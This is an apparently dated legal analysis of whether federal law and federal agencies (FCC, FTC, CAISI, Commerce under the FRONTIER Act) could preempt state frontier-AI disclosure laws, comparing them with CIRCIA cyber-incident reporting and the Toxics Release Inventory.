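California's law might therefore reach less far than its wording implies. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and does not limit this to statements made to Californians. If the federal act said nothing about the states, California could still enforce the ban against a false framework on a company's website or a false report to the state's emergency office, because states ordinarily punish deception of the public or of the state itself.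 The ban would be vulnerable to a preemption challenge if California applied it to a confidential federal filing.

The outcome is less certain for California's provision that accepts federal reports in place of state ones. A developer accused under it of filing a false federal report could argue that the state was enforcing a federal duty, as the patients tried to do in *Buckman*. California would answer that the developer chose this way to satisfy a state duty and could have filed with the state instead. New York's version is safer because the state also gets a copy of each federal report, so a developer that files a false one deceives New York too.

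Victims of the attack could sue the developer under state law for failing to secure the weights, because the duty to take reasonable care does not depend on any federal report. *Buckman* would be an obstacle only if their case rested on the lie itself, for example on a claim that Commerce would have stopped the attack if it had known the truth. Congress could remove the difficulty for states by authorizing them to sue over federal violations, as the FRONTIER Act would, but a court will not infer that power if the statute doesn't mention it.

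### How far silence works as a floor

A disclosure act that did not mention state law would be a minimum standard for most purposes. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, Illinois its audits and California its public frameworks, and other states could add laws of their own. Nobody would need to decide whether a state duty was "more protective" than a federal one, since the state would have to defend it only against a claim that it conflicted with federal law. The states could also point out that members of Congress have debated preemption repeatedly since 2025 and have written several preemption clauses. If Congress passed an act without one, *Wyeth* would support the inference that it chose to leave the states alone. Developers would reply that in *Wyeth* Congress had been silent for decades, and that a divided Congress may have left the matter to the courts.

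That uncertainty would burden the states. A developer could sue to block a state law before it took effect, or wait and raise preemption as a defense when the attorney general sought a penalty. The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force could join the litigation, and a federal statute would give it a better argument than it has now that state law conflicts with federal law. Judges in different circuits might disagree about the same deadline. What happened to Utah's HB 286 suggests that some legislators would give up before any court ruled.

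A general savings clause would protect state laws less than it appears to. The car-safety statute in *Geier* had one, under which meeting a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability, and the Court still found a conflict. A more useful clause would name the duties that states may impose, such as earlier deadlines, reports to state offices and publication of a redacted account. It would be hard to argue that publishing such an account obstructed the purposes of an act that expressly allowed it. The sponsors of S. 2938 could add such a clause without changing developers' duties to the Energy Department, but it would reopen the dispute that the bill's silence avoids.

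If the federal law said nothing about the states, developers could also still challenge state laws on interstate-commerce and First Amendment grounds. In 1963, nine years after the federal orders took effect, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the avocado growers' preemption claim but sent their interstate-commerce claim back for a new trial.

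## Standards written by an agency, and whether they could displace state law

If a federal agency wrote the detailed disclosure rules and specified which state laws they displaced, judges would have less to infer. In his December 2025 order, President Trump tried to get such rules without waiting for Congress. He told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, cable and broadcasting companies, to begin a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. He also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to publish a policy statement on when the federal ban on deceptive practices displaces state AI laws. By early December 2026, the FTC had published a proposal, and no FCC proceeding on a disclosure standard had been reported.

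### The FCC's missing proceeding

The day after Trump signed the order, Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, promised to start the proceeding (Roy 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). In January he told a trade show that the FCC had to open it within 90 days, and he compared it to the light regulation of the early internet (Broadband Breakfast 2026, *CES2026*). But under the order in the Federal Register, the 90 days begin only when the Commerce Department publishes its list of "onerous" state laws. Commerce had not published one by late June, so the FCC's deadline may never have arrived. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast listed the year's main federal attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a White House framework and the FTC's proposal.

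In September 2025, three months before the order, the FCC opened a separate inquiry into state and local rules that slow the building of telephone and fiber lines, PYMNTS reported. In paragraph 53, the FCC asked whether laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" might be among them. The FCC relied on section 253 of the Communications Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Communications Commission opened consultation* explains that this section bars states from prohibiting anyone from providing telecommunications service and allows the FCC to preempt state laws that do.

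The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected on December 18. Two of them, from Tennessee and Utah, were Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026). The group wrote that the FCC could not plausibly claim such power "unless it was prepared to regulate the entire economy". In their filing, which is on the California Attorney General's website, they also argue that paragraph 53 is too vague to tell states which laws are at risk. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* quotes them as saying that no state AI law they listed was "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks.

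INCOMPAS, a telecommunications trade association, supported the inquiry but gave modest examples, such as state limits on using AI to manage networks or detect fraud. It praised the idea because it "does not regulate AI models writ large". Even on this account, the inquiry would not reach California's SB 53, because requiring a developer to publish a safety framework does not stop anyone from building a network.

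The FCC acts more confidently when the subject is clearly telephone service. In May 2026, AT&T asked it to override California's rules on retiring copper phone lines, and by late October Carr had prepared an order to do so, according to *FCC Circulating Order to Preempt California Copper Retirement Rules* (Neenan, 2026).

Trump's order cited no statute for an AI disclosure standard. The FCC's best argument may be that the Communications Act defines an "information service" broadly, as a capability for generating, storing, transforming or retrieving information over telecommunications, which describes an online chatbot fairly well. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld an FCC rule that made internet providers publish their network practices. But that rule covered companies that sell internet access, and the court relied on a provision about market barriers for small businesses. Requiring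 an AI company to report on models it uses only internally, as SB 53 does, would go much further.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC missed its March deadline by almost four months. On July 1 the commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed statement (FTC, 2026). Its authority comes from section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

The commissioners argued that consumers reasonably expect an AI system to give the most accurate answer it can, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers the system toward some other goal. They concluded that a state law requiring such steering is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Their example was Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that the state had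 since revised the act.

The second step weakens the third. Steering deceives consumers only if the company hides it, and the FTC accepts that a company can change what users expect by telling them. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) describes a demanding standard that a notice buried in the terms of service would not meet. Still, a company that adjusted its hiring software for Colorado and prominently told users about the change could obey both laws. A court that followed the Supreme Court's 1963 avocado decision would then not find it impossible to comply with both.

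Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, had predicted most of this in February. Section 5 has no preemption clause, and it doesn't occupy the field, because every state has its own consumer protection law and the FTC often works with state enforcers. That leaves conflict preemption, which would require a state law that forces companies to deceive people. Jung, a lawyer at TechFreedom who favors a national standard, knew of no such law in force. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, found that the proposal made an aggressive case for regulating AI models as deceptive but no meaningful case for displacing state law.

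The theory also has little to do with frontier laws. SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety practices and forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, which is close to what section 5 already forbids. It doesn't require them to change any output. A model's refusal to help a hacker wouldn't be a problem either, because the proposal lets companies impose limits to prevent cyberattacks, according to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026).

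Comments on the FTC's proposed statement closed on July 31. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Inquiry into AI ‘Ideological Bias’ Draws First Amendment Objections* (2026) reported that EPIC wrote that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law, and that other opponents called the proposal unconstitutional regulation of speech. In late November the outlet still described the statement as proposed.

### When a regulation overrides state law

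A federal regulation can displace state law as completely as a statute can. The Supreme Court established this in *Fidelity Federal Savings & Loan v. de la Cuesta* (1982). Fidelity's mortgages let it demand full repayment when a borrower sold the house. California's courts allowed this only if the sale put the lender's security at risk, but a federal board had adopted a regulation that let federally chartered lenders enforce such clauses. The Court held that the California rule no longer applied to those lenders, because the board had meant to override state law and Congress had given it the power to do so.

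An agency with that power can also set a ceiling. The FCC set technical standards for the quality of cable television signals and barred cities from imposing stricter ones, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the bar in *City of New York v. FCC* (1988). When Congress authorized the FCC to set such standards in 1984, the agency had been overriding local ones for ten years, and Congress gave no sign that it disapproved.

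Two years earlier, the Court had ruled against the FCC in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The FCC had ordered states to use its depreciation method for telephone equipment, which affects what customers pay. It argued that state methods frustrated federal policy, but the Communications Act reserves regulation of local telephone service to the states. The Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers it, however useful the agency thinks its policy would be. This is the main difficulty for an FCC disclosure standard, because concern about a patchwork of state AI laws cannot give the agency power that Congress has not conferred.

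The agency must also follow a procedure that produces binding law, normally by adopting a regulation after public notice and comment or by issuing a formal order. The FTC's policy statement would not meet this requirement even if its theory of deception were right. Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the FTC framed the statement as guidance rather than a rule. Jung argues that the FTC would need to adopt a rule, under special procedures Congress imposed on its consumer protection rulemaking in the 1970s.

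An agency rule might not be enough to displace state law. In 1989 the FTC declared in a rule that certain state restrictions on eye-care businesses were unfair practices. The federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down the next year in *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC*. Section 5 of the FTC Act gives the agency power over "persons, partnerships, or corporations", and the court held that a state making law is none of these. An AI rule could avoid that problem by regulating companies instead of states, but it would then displace a state law only if judges found a real conflict between the two.

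### Who decides how far an agency's power reaches

Under *Chevron* (1984), judges accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute it administered if the interpretation was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, but they can't defer to it merely because the statute is unclear.

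The Court still recognizes genuine delegations to agencies. Congress sometimes authorizes an agency to define a term, fill in details, or regulate as it finds "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then determines the limits of that authority and checks that the agency reasoned sensibly within them, but doesn't substitute a different policy. Judges alone therefore decide whether Congress gave the agency authority over the subject of a standard, but if it did, the agency has considerable freedom over the standard's content.

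Even before *Loper Bright*, courts gave little deference to an agency's opinion that its own rules displace state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the drug manufacturer relied on the FDA's statement, in the introduction to a 2006 labeling regulation, that its approval of a label overrides contrary state law. The FDA had told the states the opposite when it proposed the regulation in 2000, and it never asked them to comment on the change. The Court gave the statement no weight. It explained that agencies have no special authority to pronounce on preemption unless Congress delegates it, but that judges may consider an agency's account of how a state law would affect the federal program, giving it weight according to its thoroughness, consistency and persuasiveness.

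The FTC avoided one of the FDA's mistakes by inviting comments. But the FDA had approved the label in question under a detailed statute, while the FTC would be interpreting a general ban on deception.

The long dispute over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, is the closest test of an agency that wants to displace state rules in a field where it has given up regulating. In an order that took effect in 2018, the FCC repealed its net-neutrality rules. It reclassified internet access as an information service, a category it has little power to regulate, and barred states from adopting similar rules of their own. Three court decisions followed:

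- In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the repeal but struck down the blanket bar on state rules. An agency that lacks authority to regulate in an area, it held, equally lacks the power to preempt state law there. The FCC could still argue that a particular state law conflicted with its order.
- In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit let California enforce its own net-neutrality law. Internet providers argued that the law conflicted with a deliberate federal choice of light regulation. The court replied that the FCC had surrendered the authority it would need to make that choice binding on the states.
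- In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit struck down a later FCC's attempt to bring the federal rules back. Applying *Loper Bright*, it decided for itself that internet access is an information service under the statute. Earlier courts had accepted the FCC's view each time it changed.

If the FCC called AI models information services, it could perhaps claim some connection to AI, but it would be putting them in the category where these courts found that the FCC could not displace state law. Calling a chatbot a telecommunications service instead would be hard to defend, since a telecommunications company transmits the user's own messages without changing them.

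These decisions don't settle every dispute over federal and state power in communications. In September 2026 a cable industry group was still arguing that the FCC could stop states from regulating broadband prices, according to Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*. No court has considered an FCC disclosure standard for AI, and the agency might offer a statutory argument nobody has made.

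### Guidance from CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) writes guidance that companies may ignore, so a developer cannot claim that it overrides a state duty. The Third Circuit rejected a similar claim in *Fellner v. Tri-Union Seafoods* (2008). Deborah Fellner sued the company for failing to warn her about mercury in its tuna, which she said had poisoned her after five years of eating mostly canned tuna. The FDA had published advice about mercury in fish, and its commissioner had written a letter arguing that federal law preempted state warning requirements for tuna. The court let her case proceed because neither the advice nor the letter had the force of law.

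States can choose to give federal guidance legal effect, as SB 53 allows for incident reporting. If CAISI published a 10-day reporting standard and California accepted it, a developer that chose to follow it and then reported on day 14 would violate SB 53, although CAISI itself could not enforce the standard. Texas's TRAIGA instead protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially following a risk-management profile published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses CAISI.

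The table compares guidance with an FCC rule and with the regulations that the FRONTIER Act would authorize.

| | CAISI guidance | FCC disclosure rule under existing law | Regulations under section 3 of the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Nobody | Companies the rule covered, if a court found that the FCC had the power | Frontier developers and their licensed auditors |
| Power from Congress | To advise | Doubtful | Explicit |
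| Effect on SB 53 | None, unless California accepts the guidance | Probably none | Some, but section 9 of the act would do most of the displacing |
| If the office writes nothing | State laws continue | State laws continue | Section 9 still applies |

### What section 3 would let Commerce decide

Section 3 would give the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security the kind of power that judges must respect under *Loper Bright*. The Under Secretary must adopt the minimum requirements for safety frameworks through public notice and comment. Each year the office must review them and make any changes it finds "necessary or appropriate". If the office required every framework to include tests for cyberattack capabilities, a developer would have trouble arguing that Congress had not authorized this, and would have to show instead that the office had reasoned badly or broken another limit in the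 act.

The bill is less clear about whether developers can be fined for ignoring such a rule. Section 4 imposes fines for violating "this section", and its list of framework requirements never mentions the regulations under section 3. Lori Trahan's office says frameworks must conform to those regulations, so the sponsors evidently meant the fines to apply. A court would probably read the two sections together, but a cross-reference to section 3 in section 4 would settle the question.

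Lori Trahan's office also calls the rulemaking power "narrow", and it seems too narrow for the Under Secretary to settle what section 9 displaces. The House text authorizes regulations on frameworks, licenses, reporting procedures and a few other subjects, but it does not authorize the office to define "new substantive obligations", the disputed phrase in the clause on state law. If the Under Secretary announced that the phrase covers New York's RAISE Act, a judge could consider the reasoning but would not have to defer to it. By contrast, in section 253 of the Communications Act, Congress told the FCC to decide which state barriers to telecommunications to preempt.

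Congress could use the act to give an agency the power to decide which state laws survive. That power would matter most in Trahan's November redraft, which would keep state laws that are "more protective". An expert office could compare state and federal audits more consistently than judges in different circuits. But the survival of state laws would then depend on the administration in office, and the Trump White House has already called a state transparency bill unfixable.

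Even without that power, framework regulations could affect state safety rules that section 9 doesn't cover, such as a required shutdown mechanism. If the Under Secretary had deliberately left developers free to test different mechanisms, a developer could make the same argument that Honda won with in its airbag case. Calling the federal requirements "minimum" would help the state, because a minimum usually leaves room for more.

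### Developers released from federal duties

Under section 3(f), the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds that determine which developers the act covers. These are the computing threshold of 10^26 operations and the revenue and spending amounts for large and very large developers. Every two years the office must review them and publish a decision on whether "an increase is warranted". An increase takes effect at least 180 days after publication.

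There is a reasonable case for letting the office raise thresholds, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed threshold could eventually cover ordinary business software and start-ups that pose no catastrophic risk. But the office could not lower a threshold, even though the bill tells it to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are often a reason to lower the threshold, since they let a developer reach the same capability with less computing. If in 2029 a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could help build a biological weapon, only Congress could bring its developer under the act.

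Suppose the Under Secretary raises the computing threshold to 10^27 operations, and a laboratory's best model took 3 × 10^26. The laboratory would no longer be a frontier developer under federal law, and its federal duties would end. It would still be one under California's SB 53, which sets the threshold at 10^26. Whether California could enforce SB 53 against the laboratory depends on section 9, which bars state duties on anyone who builds an AI model of any size. Read alone, that definition suggests that the laboratory would have no duties under either law.

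California would have a good answer, because the bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk from a frontier model, and after the increase the laboratory's model would not be one. Section 9's provisions on disclosure and auditing cover catastrophic risk, so on a literal reading they would no longer apply to this model, and California could again require a framework for it. The same argument works for models that fall below the original threshold. A developer would reply that Congress wrote "an AI model" in section 9 instead of "a frontier model" because it wanted the wider reach. Courts usually follow a statute's own definitions, so California's argument is slightly stronger.

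The argument is weaker for incident reports, because section 9's wording on safety and security incidents doesn't depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. Read literally, the two provisions would let California require this laboratory to publish a safety framework but not to report the theft of its model's weights.

States would be in a worse position if the office raised the financial thresholds. If it doubled the spending test for large developers from $1 billion to $2 billion over three years, a company that had spent $1.5 billion would still be a frontier developer and owe federal transparency and incident reports, but it would no longer have to publish a framework or hire an auditor. Its model would still be a frontier model, so the definition of catastrophic risk would not help California. If "new" obligations are those that go beyond the federal ones, the increase would make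 California's framework duty new, because it would no longer match a federal duty.

| The Under Secretary raises | Federal duties that end | Could a state require them instead? |
|---|---|---|
| The computing threshold | All of them | Frameworks and transparency reports, arguably; incident reports, less likely |
| Revenue or spending for large developers | Framework, compliance audit, quarterly risk summaries, registration | Probably not, unless "new" spares state laws older than the act |
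| Revenue or spending for very large developers | Assessment by a licensed verification organization | Probably not, and no state requires one now |

The states might cite *ACA Connects*, in which the Ninth Circuit refused to let a federal decision to stop regulating block California's law. The comparison is imperfect because the FCC had concluded that it lacked authority over the subject, whereas the Under Secretary would be using authority that Congress had granted, and an express clause would displace state law.

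A state could also challenge the increase itself in federal court. The bill requires each threshold to be at the level the Under Secretary "determines is best calculated" to cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. This wording gives the Under Secretary discretion, so a judge would ask whether the office had considered the listed factors and explained its choice. That review would protect states against a careless increase, but it would not help much against a well-documented one that a later Under Secretary might regret and, under section 3, could not reverse.

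Trahan's redraft would largely solve the problem if it kept the power to raise thresholds. Any state duty is more protective than no federal duty, so a developer released from the federal duty by a higher threshold would still have to comply with state law. The sponsors of a ceiling could get a similar result with a short amendment that barred a state duty only for developers who currently owe the matching federal duty.

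## Cyber incident reporting under CIRCIA: harmonizing federal duties and leaving state ones

The FRONTIER Act would immediately displace state duties to report AI incidents, while giving a new Commerce office 180 days to open a federal reporting channel. Congress took a different approach to hacking in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which ordered an agency to write a national reporting rule, told federal offices to reduce duplicate reporting, and left state incident laws in place. More than four and a half years later, the national reporting duty has not taken effect.

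### Who would report, and when

Companies would report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and unrelated to CAISI, the AI standards center. Under the U.S. Code, a covered organization must report a covered cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. It must report a ransom payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was too minor to count as a covered incident. It must also send updates until the incident is over and preserve the relevant data.

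Suppose an insurer concludes at 9 a.m. on Monday that ransomware has locked its claims system, and pays the attackers at noon on Tuesday. The ransom report is due by noon on Wednesday and the incident report by 9 a.m. on Thursday, though the insurer may file one report for both.

Congress left CISA to define which organizations are covered and which incidents are serious enough to report. CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), estimated that 316,244 organizations would send 210,525 reports through 2033. The rule would cost industry $1.4 billion over that period, or about $4,400 per organization. CISA expected the largest cost to be learning what the rule requires, followed by keeping records and then reporting.

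The proposal covers organizations in 16 sectors, including energy, health care and finance, if they exceed the federal size limit for a small business. Some, such as hospitals and certain defense contractors, are covered at any size, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, so a large AI developer would probably be covered. If hackers stole a model's weights, the developer would probably have to tell CISA even if nobody was hurt, whereas the three state frontier laws require a report of such a theft only if someone was hurt.

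CISA cannot fine a company for missing a deadline. If it suspects that a company has not reported an incident, it must first ask the company about it. If the company does not answer adequately within 72 hours, the director can issue a subpoena, and the US Attorney General can ask a federal court to enforce it. The proposed rule adds procedures through which a company could lose its federal contracts, as well as penalties for knowingly false reports. State attorneys general have no part in enforcing the act.

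### A rule fourteen months past its deadline

These duties do not yet bind companies because under the statute they take effect on the dates set in CISA's final rule. Congress gave the agency 24 months to propose a rule and another 18 to finish it. CISA published its proposal on April 4, 2024, so the final version was due in early October 2025.

The agency missed that date and set a new target of May 2026. It then planned more industry meetings for March and April, but a lapse in DHS funding delayed them until June. More than 1,200 people took part, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). CISA also missed its next target of September 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the agency sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1 and that the review was still pending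 on November 11. There was no sign of a published rule by early December, fourteen months after the statutory deadline. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expected the rule to take effect in early 2027.

Most of the delay came from disputes over questions Congress had left open. Companies objected that the proposal covered too many of them, would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, demanded sensitive information and did too little to align with other federal rules, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). The final rule could still change who must report and what counts as an incident, but the statute bars CISA from setting a deadline for incident reports shorter than 72 hours.

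Companies can already report voluntarily. The act's limits on how governments may use reports also cover voluntary ones and, unlike the reporting duties, do not depend on the final rule. Protection for companies that report therefore seems to have begun years before any obligation to report.

### How one federal report can replace another

Many companies already reported cyber incidents to other agencies, so Congress created the Cyber Incident Reporting Council, led by the Secretary of Homeland Security, to "coordinate, deconflict, and harmonize" federal incident reporting. The provision creating the council gives no federal body any new regulatory power. The council can recommend a common form, but each agency decides whether to change its own rules.

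In September 2023 DHS sent Congress the council's report, which counted 52 federal reporting requirements in effect or proposed, according to *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023). IT Brew's *cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex federal report finds* (2023) explained that 45 of these were active, spread across 22 agencies, and the other seven were expected. Robert Silvers, the DHS official who chaired the council, said federal agencies themselves knew the requirements had become "too much of a patchwork", according to Insurance Journal's *US Federal Agencies Aim to Streamline ‘Hodgepodge’ of Cyber Reporting Rules* (2023).

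All 52 requirements are federal, so preempting every state breach law would not have reduced the duplication that the council was created to fix.

According to TechTarget, DHS found that the agencies differed on definitions, deadlines, content and filing methods, and urged them to adopt a model definition of a reportable incident wherever practicable. The council also made three proposals to Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* that the recommendations could reduce duplication if agencies carried them out. CISA said it used the model definition as far as it could in its own proposal.

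The act also contains a more direct remedy, an exception that lets a company skip the CISA report if another federal agency already receives a similar one. Four conditions must hold:

1. A federal law, regulation or contract requires the company to report the incident to another federal agency.
2. That report contains "substantially similar" information and is due within a "substantially similar" time.
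3. The other agency has a written agreement with CISA and a working way to share reports.
4. The other agency passes the report on in time.

The fourth condition could be hard to meet. FindLaw's copy of the section on sharing gives an agency up to 24 hours to forward a report, but it also requires each agreement to keep to the act's overall timeline. On a strict reading, if a company files with the other agency at hour 71, that agency has one hour to forward the report to CISA.

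Infosecurity Magazine notes that about 72,000 defense contractors and subcontractors already report cyber incidents to the Defense Department, and that they are the largest sector-based category in the proposed rule. If the Defense Department signed an agreement with CISA, the exception could let many of them report each attack once. Without an agreement, they would have to report it twice, no matter how similar the two forms were.

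The exception removes only the duty to report to CISA. Another provision preserves every federal agency's existing authority over cybersecurity, so a company that owes reports to two other agencies must still file both. CISA can get a company's report from another agency, but the act does not create a single filing that satisfies every federal agency.

CISA said in 2024 that it would try to complete the agreements before the rule took effect. It is unconfirmed whether any are ready. Other agencies' duty to forward reports also begins only with the final rule. In September 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

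### Why the exception stops at federal agencies

CIRCIA has no clause displacing state incident or breach laws. Its savings clause protects only federal authority, so the states rely on the act's silence, as they would under S. 2938. According to CISA, all 50 states require companies to report or publicly disclose at least some cyber incidents that expose data. Most of those laws are meant to protect consumers, often by requiring the company to tell the people whose information leaked. CIRCIA is meant mainly to show the federal government what attackers are doing, so both kinds of report can be useful after the same attack.

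A state report cannot replace one to CISA, because the exception applies only to reports made to "another Federal agency". The NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, urged CISA to accept substantially similar reports made to states, citing its own model law on insurers' data security. The American Council of Life Insurers made a similar point, telling DHS that 21 states had adopted a version of the model law, which also has a 72-hour deadline (InsuranceNewsNet, *American Council of Life Insurers Issues Public Comment to Homeland Security*).

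The request is sensible but hard to reconcile with the statute, which ties the exception to agreements between CISA and federal agencies. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would not defer to a looser reading by CISA. Unless Congress amends the act, the insurer in the earlier example would have to report the same ransomware attack to both its state insurance commissioner and CISA within 72 hours. The council cannot remove this duplication either, because its mandate covers only federal requirements.

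If a state required reports in less than 72 hours, a company might argue that the limit on CISA also bars the state from doing so. That argument looks weak because the limit is addressed to CISA's director and does not mention other regulators.

### What a regulator may do with a report

The act does override state law on one subject, the reports themselves. Its information-sharing section prevents state public-records laws from forcing their release. It also bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information obtained "solely through reporting directly to" CISA to regulate the reporting company, including through enforcement actions.

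Because of the word "solely," a state can still act on what a hospital tells it about an attack, even if the hospital also told CISA. It can also act on a tip from an employee or a news story. But a state with no reporting law of its own might never learn of the incident, because the act provides for sharing named reports among federal agencies and requires CISA to hide the victim's identity when it shares information with industry or the public.

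A regulator can also lift the restriction by expressly letting companies meet its own reporting requirement through a CISA filing. A state insurance commissioner, for example, could accept the CISA report in place of a state form and still use the information to regulate the insurer.

But a separate rule limits what the commissioner could do in a hearing. No state or federal court or regulatory body may admit a CISA report as evidence, and opposing parties cannot obtain it through discovery. The same applies to drafts and other documents created only to prepare the report. The rule has no exception for regulators that accept CISA reports, so the commissioner might learn from a report that an insurer had ignored a known weakness, yet have to prove it from server logs, emails and other records the insurer kept for its own purposes.

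The rules are different when CISA has to subpoena a company. If the company's response shows possible grounds for prosecution or regulatory action, CISA's director may pass the information to the US Attorney General or a federal regulator, who can use it against the company. The section of the U.S. Code that allows this does not mention state officials.

| Where the information comes from | Can a federal regulator use it against the company? | Can a state regulator? |
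|---|---|---|
| The company's report to CISA | Only if the regulator accepts CISA reports in place of its own | Same |
| The company's answer to CISA's first request | Same as a report | Same as a report |
| The company's response to a subpoena | Yes, if CISA passes it on | The act gives CISA no express power to pass it on |
| A separate report required by the regulator | Yes | Yes |
| Logs and other ordinary business records | Yes | Yes |

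These limits are meant to encourage the candid, detailed reports that CISA needs to warn other targets. They also make it harder for regulators to find out whether the company's own carelessness let the attackers in.

### One report for several AI regulators

A federal AI act could copy CIRCIA's exception and extend it to state offices. A developer that reported a critical safety incident to New York within 72 hours would then also meet its federal duty, provided New York promptly sent the report to Commerce. The three state laws already provide for the reverse, in which a federal report satisfies the state duty. Together, these provisions would let a company report once without any state losing its power to set a shorter deadline or to sue. That would address much of the complaint about duplicate filings, but companies would still have to learn several sets of rules.

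The FRONTIER Act's incident reports might fit CIRCIA's existing exception. They would go to a federal office within 72 hours, so a developer that reports stolen weights to Commerce might not have to report them to CISA as well. Commerce and CISA would first have to sign an agreement, and the two reports would have to be similar enough.

CIRCIA's history is a strong argument against ending state duties before federal ones begin. If Congress had displaced state breach laws when it enacted CIRCIA, a private retailer whose customer records leaked at any time since March 2022 would have had no duty to disclose the leak unless another federal rule applied. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act could fairly reply that their bill defines developers and incidents in the statute, while CIRCIA left those definitions to the agency. The Commerce office would only need to open a reporting channel, which should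 take much less time. Sharing agreements are harder to speed up because they depend on two agencies, so if a bill made relief from double reporting depend on them, that relief would probably take a long time.

Congress could also weaken state enforcement through a confidentiality clause, even if it let states set stricter duties. If an AI act copied CIRCIA's ban on using reports as evidence, California could still accept the federal report in place of its own, but its attorney general could not use that report in court if it turned out to be false. New York requires a copy of each federal report, but a developer could argue that the copy is protected too. Both states could solve this by requiring a separate state report, but that would bring back the duplication their laws were designed to prevent. The FRONTIER Act is better for states in this respect because attorneys general who opt in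 could receive incident reports and sue under the federal act.

### How AI reporting differs

CISA's rule would cover more than 300,000 organizations, many without cybersecurity lawyers. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a federal AI office could know every company it regulates and would not need years to decide who is covered. Overlapping reports would also cost much less in total, which weakens the case for displacing state law to save money.

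Cybersecurity regulators share a basic vocabulary. CIRCIA describes an incident partly as a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. AI has no agreed equivalent, since the state laws, the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938 each define an incident differently. Two offices could therefore receive reports on different events and believe they had the same information, and a test of "substantially similar" reports would be harder to apply to AI incidents.

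On the other hand, the AI definitions are few and recent. Three states started from the same template, so agreeing on a common definition now would be much easier than it has been for 22 federal agencies with 45 separate incident reporting requirements.

State and federal AI reports also have nearly the same purpose, to warn officials of catastrophic risk. State breach laws and CIRCIA mostly serve different purposes, which makes keeping both easier to justify. Defenders of separate state AI reports must rely more on the possibility that the federal office will respond slowly or not at all.

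The case for shielding reports from regulators is weaker for some AI incidents. A developer whose model weights are stolen is a crime victim, like a hacked hospital, but one that loses control of its own model is closer to a manufacturer whose product has failed. State officials would have good reason to use the second developer's report in deciding whether it had broken the law.

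## Toxic releases and bioengineered food: two earlier disclosure laws

CIRCIA has not yet required any company to file a report, so it is weak evidence of how federal and state disclosure duties work side by side. Two other federal laws have been in force long enough to judge. In 1986 Congress set a minimum standard by requiring factories to report their toxic pollution while leaving state law alone. In 2016 it ordered a national label for genetically engineered food that replaced state labeling rules, immediately ending Vermont's.

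### What factories report

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act followed a 1984 leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. The act required each state to set up an emergency response commission and local planning committees, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). A facility must notify its local committee if it holds more than a set amount of an extremely hazardous substance.

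The act also created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of chemical pollution. A facility in a covered industry must report if it has at least 10 full-time employees and, in one year, makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds. The thresholds are much lower for a few persistent chemicals, such as lead. The facility must report by July 1 each year how much of each chemical it released into the air, water and land in the previous year, and how much it treated, recycled or sent elsewhere. It files with both the EPA and an official in its state, so the state has the data even if the EPA does nothing with it.

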